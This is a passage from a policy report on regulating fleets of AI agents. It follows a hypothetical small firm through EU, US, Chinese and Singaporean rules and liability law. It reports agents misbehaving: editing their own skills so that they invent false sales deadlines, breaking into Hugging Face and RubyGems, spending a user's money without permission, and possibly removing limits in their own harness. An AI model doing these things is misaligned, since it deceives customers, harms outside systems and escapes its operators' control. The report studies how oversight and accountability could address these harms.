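where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Suppose Pellworth's model has 27 billion parameters and its sales letters and trading records come to 100 million tokens, about as much text as 250,000 letters of 300 words. The extra training then takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The lowest possible threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 2,000 times as much. Pellworth would need some 200 billion tokens to reach it.

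Someone who crossed the line with an ordinary model would become a new provider, but their documentation, training-data summary and copyright policy would need to cover only the alteration, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. With a systemic-risk model, they would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission.

The Commission chose a high threshold to avoid burdening everyone who adapts a model. The threshold uses computing power as a proxy for a significant change in what the model can do or the risk it poses. Computing power is a poor proxy for changes to safety training, because removing a model's refusals can take very little of it. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a powerful model and a firm that teaches it to write more formally may both use thousands of times less computing power than the threshold.

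A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can be excused from some documentation duties, provided that anyone may use, modify and distribute the model. It loses this exemption if it charges for commercial use or if the model poses systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The exemption helps the company that trained Pellworth's model, but its main effect on Pellworth may be to leave it with less information about the model it is altering.

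The Omnibus treats free tools similarly. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The volunteers who write skills for ClawHub would therefore not have to explain to Pellworth how those skills work, even if Pellworth used them in a high-risk system.

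### The argument that the Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that most of the AI Act applies to agents in principle but fits them poorly, because its drafters had a different kind of technology in mind.

The Act regulates particular models or systems whose risks someone can identify before they go on the market. But an agent's risks depend heavily on where it works and what it is allowed to do there. The researchers' main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The first version lost money, partly because it sold novelty metal cubes below cost. A later version with better tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This is only one case, and the losses were trivial, but it shows how a test in one office can fail to predict what happens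 in another.

Responsibility for an agent is also divided among several parties. The model's developer knows most about the model, the operator about the task, and the maker of a tool may know why a particular action went wrong. The Act relies on these parties sharing information, but toolmakers are often neither model providers nor system providers and have few duties. The duty to report a serious incident depends on showing that the AI system caused it, which is hard when several components contributed.

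This part of the argument applies less to Pellworth than to most firms. Pellworth trained the final version of the model, chose the harness, and runs both on its own machines, so nearly all the relevant information is in one building, but nobody looks at it.

Finally, regulators receive most of their information before a system goes on the market or in periodic updates, and an accurate report can be out of date within weeks. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to be able to see how agents behave on a continuing basis. They also want policymakers to pay more attention to the tools and permissions that agents receive, and to use contract, tort and financial law.

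It is hard to see who would do the continuing monitoring. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its tasks in late 2025, and Germany's draft law foresaw 100 full-time posts for its national authority. METR, which concentrates almost entirely on the risks of agents built on frontier models, employs 30 people. The AI Office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR pays $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. These figures come from the researchers' own paper, and they suggest that the additional monitoring it calls for would be difficult even for large companies. It seems out of reach for thousands of firms like Pellworth unless most of the work is automated or somebody else does it.

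The paper also concentrates on agents that are high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk, which the Act regulates most strictly. Pellworth's agents probably meet neither condition. For small operators, the Act's scope matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests, because many of the provisions it criticises would not apply to them.

### State laws on frontier developers

American states have taken a different approach. Instead of classifying systems by their use, their frontier laws single out developers by size.

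California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also sets thresholds for computing power and revenue.

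Pellworth's extra training run would have to be about six million times larger to reach California's compute threshold. None of the thresholds depends on how many agents a firm runs. A company with 50,000 agents and a billion dollars in revenue would also fall outside SB 53 if it had only downloaded its model or rented it from a lab. A start-up that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP but earned little would have the reporting duties but would not have to publish a plan.

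These laws avoid the EU's difficulty of deciding in advance what an agent is for. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but warn that laws confined to large developers may miss the risks of highly capable agents that smaller organisations build or run. Supporters could reply that the laws were never meant to cover such risks. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and a fleet of pushy sales agents would do far less harm than that. The reply is weaker for a criminal group, which could do serious damage with a strong open-weight model without training one of its own.

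### Singapore's and China's frameworks

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, official guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The framework has no threshold for size or computing power. It advises organisations to assess and limit the risks before they start, make specific people accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

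Under the framework, Pellworth would decide which tasks are suitable for agents and give each agent only the tools and data it needs, so a sales agent would have no access to the trading account. An employee would approve important or irreversible actions, such as a large trade, and the firm would test the agents before use and monitor them afterwards. This advice addresses Pellworth's actual weaknesses much more directly than anything the AI Act currently requires of it, but following the framework is voluntary.

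China has gone further towards a policy specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies led by the internet regulator issued *Implementation Opinions* on using and developing agents. The document combines support for the industry with plans for controls such as risk grading, digital identities and registration of agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents it as part of the national "AI plus" campaign to spread AI through the economy. Earlier Chinese rules focused on generative AI, model filing, content and data, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

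The opinions are a policy statement, and in China such documents mostly direct officials, who may then write detailed rules. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) also calls the opinions high-level. Until detailed rules exist, Pellworth cannot know whether it would have to register one fleet, 400 agents or nothing. Registration could still reach small operators in a way that the AI Act and the American state laws do not, because an authority would know that a fleet existed before anyone complained about it.

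China's binding rules are aimed mainly at companies that offer AI services to the public. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt firms that use the technology without offering it to the public in China, and Pellworth is probably one of these. In July 2026 China also introduced rules on human-like AI, which Zhao describes in *China's new AI rules*. They cover services that imitate a human personality and build an emotional relationship with the user. An agent that sends a price list to a shop in Shenzhen would not normally be covered, but one that befriended the shopkeeper to win the order might be.

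## The view that regulation should stay on the labs and their models

American frontier laws exclude Pellworth by design. Supporters of this approach want the strictest AI rules to apply to the few companies that train the most capable models, and they expect ordinary law to cover most of what others do with those models.

### Why regulate a few companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that whether a law covers a company should depend much more on facts about the company, such as its research budget, than on the properties of a single model or the purpose it is used for. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten.

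Building such a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so new and dangerous abilities should appear in these firms first. Nobody yet knows how serious the dangers are, so Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public learn what the firms are discovering. A rule addressed to Pellworth would add little, because Pellworth works with abilities that a larger company has already published.

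Supporters of this view compare labs with banks. Regulators can approve a pill as a product because it doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's safe product can turn risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so American regulators supervise the bank itself. Similarly, a lab might let a spy steal a training method, or miss an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems, and a law that looked only at finished models would catch neither.

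Some faults also enter a model during training, and only the developer can do much about them. If a model has learned to deceive people, an operator who rents it will probably not notice and could not retrain it. One repair at the lab would protect every fleet that uses the model. This argument is good where operators rent a lab's model or run an unaltered copy, but weaker for Pellworth, whose own training may have introduced faults the developer never saw.

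Cost is another concern. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on research can pay for auditors, but a firm of ten people would struggle to, and so would its regulator. Suppose an inspector needs a week to examine one fleet. One person would need about 200 years to inspect 10,000 fleets once, and Pellworth's agents could make another 2,800 changes to their skills during the week of its inspection. These figures are invented, but Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise argue that officials who understand AI are scarce and should work where the need is greatest.

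Their main example of a costly rule on users is HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that use AI in decisions about access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that it defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. But by their own account the bill exempted users that count as small businesses, and one badly drafted definition does not show that every rule on users must be so broad.

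Some proposals for regulating the labs do not depend on trusting them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, wants enforceable federal rules because each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years. An article in Lawfare describes another design, in which a government agency would supervise a self-regulatory body that makes binding rules for all frontier developers.

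### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

The labs largely favour federal rules addressed to themselves. OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The draft puts the company's June policy framework into legislative form, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

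Its main rival in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, praised the act for "focusing only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Neither proposal had become law by early November.

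The table compares them. The draft's thresholds come from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the June framework. The draft's other terms come from press reports, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The last column follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
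|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ FLOP of training | Over 10²⁶ FLOP of training |
| Developers covered | Those with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | All that train such a model, with more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and more again above $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Periodic reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A yearly audit for large developers; very large ones also need a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |
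| Harm that justifies stopping a model | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | The same |
| Causes that count | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, some crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading a user's control |
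| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders |

The government could act much faster under the FRONTIER Act than under Anthropic's draft. The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 45 days before completing a technical assessment, and then issue a renewable 90-day order. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge before stopping a model, and would bar every other federal agency from stopping one.

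Anthropic has an obvious interest in that restriction. In June, American export controls led it to withdraw two models for almost three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Institute for Law & AI argued that the episode made a federal statute urgent. Charlie Bullock of the institute called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

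Accounts of Anthropic's draft describe no duties for operators. The June framework places its requirements on frontier developers and leaves states free to regulate other matters, such as consumer protection. If one of Pellworth's agents lied to an American shopkeeper about a discount, the shopkeeper's state could still act against Pellworth under its own law.

The FRONTIER Act would also let states regulate how deployers and users employ AI. In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods concluded that an earlier draft by two of the Act's sponsors would similarly leave many of the legal risks of using AI unchanged.

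But states would lose the power to impose new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. For this purpose, the bill counts anyone who trains or owns a model for internal use as a developer, whatever their size, and excludes only those who solely deploy models. Pellworth trained its model further, so it would probably count as a developer. A state might then be unable to make Pellworth report on the dangers of its altered model, even though Pellworth would be far too small for the federal duties to apply. This gap would matter more if a small firm had altered a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks than it does for a model that writes sales letters, where it matters little.

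The bill's compute threshold also leaves it unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes a large model is covered. The threshold counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a small firm that fine-tuned an open-weight model above the threshold would become a frontier developer and have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Pellworth would not become one on either reading, because its model is so small that even the original training would fall far short of the threshold.

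### Conditions on releasing open weights

Because a developer cannot recall published weights, a law aimed at developers has to apply before publication. The FRONTIER Act does not ban open weights, but it lists their release as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer deploys a model that is significant enough to call for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had run a frontier model only on its own servers would have to publish a report with the results of its risk assessments when it released the weights. The Secretary of Commerce could stop the release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

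A useful assessment would assume that some users will remove the model's refusals. Suppose a model refuses to plan an attack on a hospital's network but could plan one well after a day of extra training. Tests on the unaltered model would make the release look much safer than it is. The bill leaves most of the detail to later regulations, which may or may not require developers to test altered versions.

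An emergency order would apply to altered copies of a model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them, so someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights a month earlier could probably keep using them.

PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* covers a letter whose signatories opposed restrictions on open models and feared such limits could push innovation overseas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that protectionist bans would not address his company's most serious security concerns. His answer does not settle the harder question of how to treat open models that do have dangerous capabilities.

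### Model deployment cards

Tests before release cannot show what agents will do afterwards. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish a "model deployment card", a report on how their models behave in use. The idea was one of those explored at an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, labs, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies.

Part of the card would cover use inside the lab, including agents' attempts to escape and signs that they collude. The rest would cover how often people misuse the models, how many jailbreaks succeed, and how often customers' agents cheat or oversell. Companies might publish a card each quarter and reserve some information for auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues would begin with voluntary publication, hoping that one company's example would put pressure on the others. They expect the work to be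 manageable because developers already have most of the data.

If Pellworth rented its model from a lab, its agents' invented deadlines might appear in the figure for overselling. But if the lab served a million agents and 1 percent of them oversold, all 400 of Pellworth's agents could be doing it and make up only 4 percent of the cases. A regulator reading the card would learn that some agents were overselling, but not which customers to investigate.

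A company that hosts open-weight models for others could publish a similar card, but no card would cover Pellworth, which runs its own model.

### Foreign models, altered copies and the time to prepare

A foreign developer may ignore an American law. The FRONTIER Act covers entities that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, which might include a Chinese company whose model Americans download, but making that company submit to American audits would be harder. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, regards verification as a basic obstacle to regulating frontier development around the world. He considers regulating how people use AI within a country broadly feasible and already under way. An American regulator can visit a firm in Ohio much more easily than a laboratory in Hangzhou. Koonin's view nearly reverses Ball and Ramakrishnan's priorities.

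Compute thresholds also depend on dangerous abilities continuing to require large amounts of compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this once seemed a reasonable assumption. While labs improved their models mainly by making training runs larger, regulators could track the scarce chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how OpenAI undermined that assumption in 2024 with o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They doubt that hundreds of small models running in parallel are necessarily less dangerous than one large model.

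They use this point against laws that rely on training compute, but it also weakens the case for regulating only large companies, because a small operator can run hundreds of small models too. They also imagine a lab that uses its own model to trade for profit in financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the trading strategy and the systems around the model. Pellworth has both but is not a lab. If dangerous abilities became cheap to develop, officials could not extend the FRONTIER Act to smaller developers on their own authority, because the bill lets them raise its thresholds but not lower them.

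Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They think that if dangerous abilities spread widely, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no "very good answer" for systems behind the frontier. They also think strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about large investments to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

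Such investments take time, which regulating the labs could help provide. A frontier lab will often reach a dangerous ability before open-weight developers do, and defenders can use the interval even if it lasts only months. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. If software makers fix such flaws before a comparable open-weight model appears, a criminal's fleet will have fewer to exploit. Mandatory testing and reporting would make people outside the lab more likely to learn of a dangerous ability in time to respond.

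How much this helps depends on how fast defenders work, because a repair protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. If the interval were six months, and each hospital updated its systems once a year on dates spread evenly through the year, half the hospitals would still be exposed when the open-weight model arrived.

Preparation is also further along for biological risks, where Anthropic can recommend specific measures such as screening orders for synthetic genes and watching for new outbreaks. It calls the equivalent work on loss of control "less developed", and lists ways to detect, contain and shut down AI systems outside their developers' control as directions for research. Defending against a runaway fleet would require those measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan would leave ordinary harms, such as Pellworth's false deadlines, to existing law or separate rules, and do not claim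 that regulating the labs would prevent them.

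## The view that operators should answer for their agents

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave ordinary harms to existing law, under which liability usually starts with whoever used the tool. Supporters of operator liability want to build on that. Pellworth chose to sell to small shops, let its agents quote prices without approval, and run 400 of them rather than forty. It keeps the profit, and it can read the letters, narrow an agent's permissions or switch the agent off at any time. The company that trained the model has probably never heard of Pellworth. If somebody else paid for the damage, Pellworth would gain by running more agents and watching them less.

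Agents already make costly mistakes even when no one intends harm. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites a case in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission. The same safeguard failure might have allowed a much larger loss.

Operator liability would also apply to the labs when they run agents themselves, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on that incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

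### How the law treats an agent that intends nothing

No court can fine or imprison a program, so unless the law makes agents legal persons, liability has to fall on a person or company behind the agent. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a survey by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists four candidates: the developer of the model, the vendor that packaged it as an agent, the business that gave it credentials and a task, and the employee who started it, sometimes without telling the business. Choosing among them is hard because many laws depend on what someone intended.

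If liability requires an intention and software has none, a company could reduce its legal risk by replacing an employee with an agent. To prevent this, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) to apply objective standards of behaviour, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and to hold the people and companies behind the agent responsible. A Pellworth employee who writes "this price ends tonight", knowing that it doesn't, has lied. An agent that writes the same sentence because it is following a skill may have no belief about the deadline, but the shopkeeper reads the same false statement. Under an objective standard, any lack of belief would not be a defence for Pellworth.

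Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human ones. An employer who can't watch an employee all day relies on pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. He wants rules that make agents' activity more visible and rules on liability. His argument complicates the case for operator liability, since an operator who must answer for 400 agents may have less control over them than a manager has over 400 staff.

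### Contract, negligence and the comparison with employees

Some claims need no proof of fault. If a Pellworth agent agrees to sell a shop twenty cases of coffee at half price, Pellworth has probably made a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no human reviews them, as Dickinson Wright explains. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had told the customer.

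Other victims have to show that the operator was careless. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists the usual elements of a negligence claim: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. A shopkeeper who rushed to buy stock because of a false deadline might fail to show a recognised injury, because American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. A claim for misrepresentation or a complaint under consumer protection law would suit that case better. The negligence claim might be stronger if an agent had wrecked the shop's stock records.

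How much care is reasonable? The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in 1947: a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*, that is, if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose it takes three minutes to read each change that a Pellworth agent makes to its skills. At 400 changes a day, review takes 20 hours and costs €600 at €30 an hour. If one change in 5,000 leads to a loss of €20,000, the expected loss is €1,600 a day. A reviewer who caught half of the bad changes would prevent €800 of that, so Pellworth would be careless not to review the changes. If only one change in 20,000 were that harmful, review would prevent €200 in losses a day, and the test would not require it. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, and nobody has good figures for *P*, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions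 about the same fleet.

Employers face a stricter rule for their staff, called vicarious liability. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist during a round, the employer pays even if it trained and supervised the driver perfectly. The employer can escape liability if the driver was off on business of his own. Applying this rule to AI agents would mean treating them like staff, but the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent.

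Dickinson Wright argues that this makes things worse for companies, which cannot claim that a tool acted for its own purposes. But the owner of an ordinary tool is not automatically liable whenever it fails, and a claimant may have to prove that the owner chose or maintained it carelessly. Vicarious liability would remove that burden, but it normally requires a wrong by the employee, and software cannot commit one in law. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would fill this gap by letting a court ask whether the agent's conduct would have been careless in a human.

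### Strict liability and computer crime

Under strict liability, an operator would pay for the harm its agents caused, however careful it had been. American law already applies this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. One argument for extending it to fleets draws on the economist Steven Shavell, who showed in 1980 that negligence rules control how carefully people act but not how much they do. Suppose a carefully run sales agent earns Pellworth €2 a day but causes strangers €3 a day of unavoidable harm. Pellworth owes nothing under negligence, so it keeps the agent running. Strict liability would turn the agent's profit into a loss of €1 a day, and Pellworth would switch it off. An operator can add an agent by copying a folder, so the number of agents may matter as much as the care it takes with each.

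Strict liability would also burden harmless operators, because a hobbyist would have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, not for everyone who runs an agent.

Criminal liability generally depends on a person's state of mind. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and anyone who loses at least $5,000 can also sue under it. Johnson reports that under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, said he would not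 consider charges under the present law for hacks like the one on Hugging Face.

Guilt can depend on exactly what the law requires someone to have intended. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread much further than he had planned and disabled part of the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he only had to intend the access, not the damage. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. If an agent that Pellworth had told to sell coffee used a leaked password to read a rival's price list, nobody at Pellworth would have decided to enter the rival's system.

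Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the organisation behind the first such hack could say it did not know its agents might do this. Several have now happened, so he argues that AI companies can no longer say this. His argument is persuasive about carelessness but less so about crime, because a company can know that agents sometimes break in without knowing that one is about to break into a particular system. Pellworth's employees, who don't read the logs, might never learn that one of their agents had broken in unless a victim wrote to them, so a rule that depends on actual knowledge of a break-in gives operators a reason not to check.

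In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered who is acting when an agent visits a website. Amazon had told the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's site, and Perplexity had let its users keep using it there. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court rejected a lower court's preliminary injunction against Perplexity and treated a person, not the agent, as the one who accesses the site. It can be hard to tell whether that person is the user or the company that supplies the agent. It is easier with Pellworth, because the firm built the agents, runs them and gives them their tasks.

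### AB 316 and the bills in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Pellworth modified its model and uses it, so the law would apply if a shopkeeper in Sacramento sued it under California law. But AB 316 creates no new claim, penalty or standard of care. The shopkeeper would still have to prove a case under some other rule, and Pellworth could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party shared the blame.

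The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would create new liability, though only for hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that both operators and developers would face criminal and civil liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators or developers. Murphy spoke of prison for the heads of big AI companies.

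In law, a person is reckless if they ignore a risk they knew about, so it is odd to ask whether an agent was reckless. Hawley applies the term to the user. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants users to be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", and to face criminal charges when they knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes. On that reading, Pellworth would risk liability if it gave its agents a password-cracking tool and stopped watching them. The risk would be lower if an ordinary sales agent found an unexpected way into a rival's system.

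The bill requires less proof against developers than against operators, because "had reason to know" covers a company that should have realised the risk and didn't. Pellworth trained its model further, so the standard it faced would depend on whether a court called it a developer. Accounts of the bill mention no minimum size for either role, unlike the frontier laws. The bill would not cover Pellworth's false deadlines, because they involve no hacking. It had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its survey.

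Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act focuses on developers. She released a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, specifies that the suits would be for damages. The terms could change a good deal, since a discussion draft invites comments before a bill exists.

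An operator's liability also depends on the law where it is based. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most claims for carelessness to national law. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software that comes onto the market from December 2026. Under it, private individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a shop could not claim for lost profits.

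### Who bears the loss under providers' terms

Providers can shift losses to operators by contract, without waiting for a new law. Dickinson Wright describes the updated commercial terms of one large provider, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. A firm of ten people usually cannot negotiate such terms. If its agent runs on a rented model and sends every customer the wrong price, the firm may have to absorb the whole loss even if the fault lay in the model.

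The terms bind only the parties who agreed to them, so a shopkeeper who didn't can still sue the provider if some law gives the shopkeeper a claim. The contract then helps determine which of the two companies ultimately pays. Pellworth has even less protection than a renting firm, because open-weight licences commonly offer the model without warranty and Pellworth has no paid service to complain about.

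Two proposals would restrict these terms. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make developers' terms unenforceable if they waived users' rights or unreasonably limited liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a similar rule in a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. If either became law, a provider could no longer use such terms to escape responsibility for a defective model, though its customers would still answer for how they used it.

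### What a careful operator would do

Liability law rarely lists the precautions an operator should take, but those for a fleet are not hard to identify, and several resemble the advice in Singapore's framework. Pellworth would begin by listing every agent, including subagents and scheduled jobs, and naming one employee as the owner of each. Each of its ten employees would own forty agents. In making the list, Pellworth would also find agents that someone had set up for a trial in the spring and forgotten.

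Each agent would then get only the access its task requires. Spending limits on individual agents add up, so if 150 trading agents may each risk €5,000, the fleet can lose €750,000. Pellworth would therefore set a second limit for the whole fleet and ask the broker or the bank to enforce it, because an agent that can edit its own harness might remove a limit stored there.

Logs should record what each agent did, which version of its skills it was using and which employee had approved that version. Pellworth would store the logs where the agents cannot change them. It would also switch the agents' background reviews to draft mode, so that a new skill has no effect until someone approves it. Twenty hours of reading a day is too much for ten people with other jobs. They could only spot-check formatting changes and read every change that affects prices, payments, permissions or promises to customers.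 If one change in ten were of that kind, the reading would take two hours a day in total. This rule would have caught the skill that invents deadlines, provided the changes were sorted reliably. A second model could sort them, but Pellworth would have to check its work too.

Finally, Pellworth needs a way to stop everything at once. Shutting down the harness might leave a subagent running on a rented server or an order open at the broker, so the procedure should also cancel the agents' credentials and say who closes the trades. Pellworth should rehearse the procedure on an ordinary day, because it may turn out to depend on a password that only one agent has.

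Pellworth could use such records in court to show what it had done to prevent the harm. But a log might also prove that an employee saw the false deadlines in May and did nothing until July. That risk gives operators a reason to keep fewer records, unless courts or legislators treat missing logs as evidence of carelessness.

### When the operator cannot pay or nobody can find it

The threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent when the operator has little to lose. Suppose Pellworth owns €200,000 and its fleet has a one percent chance each year of causing €5 million of damage. The expected damage is €50,000 a year, but Pellworth can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is €2,000. If a precaution cost €10,000 a year and removed the danger, Pellworth would save money by skipping it. A one-person company with a laptop and €500 in the bank would have even less reason to buy it.

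Many small losses cause a different problem. If 5,000 shops each lose €40, the total is €200,000, but none of them will hire a lawyer. A state attorney general or a group action could collect the claims if somebody recognised the pattern. Suing across borders adds to the cost, because the shopkeeper in Sacramento might win in California and then have to ask a court in Pellworth's country to enforce the judgment. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), an Indian research centre's working paper with the same title as Kolt's article, lists cross-border disputes and the division of liability between developers, vendors and users as unresolved.

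A victim may not know whom to sue, as Scott Shambaugh found after an agent attacked him in a blog post. Even a large company's fleet can be hard to identify. In May 2026 hundreds of hostile packages hit RubyGems, a public registry of software components, which had to stop accepting new users for a time. Dickinson Wright recounts that independent researchers later linked the packages to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some had "oai" in their names and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. A careful criminal would avoid names that point to the operator, and a self-sovereign agent might have no operator left to sue.

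If one operator runs all the agents that could have done the damage, nobody needs to prove which one did it. Pellworth, for example, answers for the letter whichever of its 400 agents sent it. Responsibility is harder to assign when several operators' agents interact. If three firms' trading agents react to each other's orders and a small company's share price collapses, each firm can say that its own agents would have done no harm alone.

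Courts have faced similar problems. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. California's highest court made each hunter responsible unless he could prove that the shot was not his. This rule works for two hunters but is much less practical for fifty fleets in a market, some of them anonymous. It also requires proof that each operator was careless.

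### Insurance and shared liability

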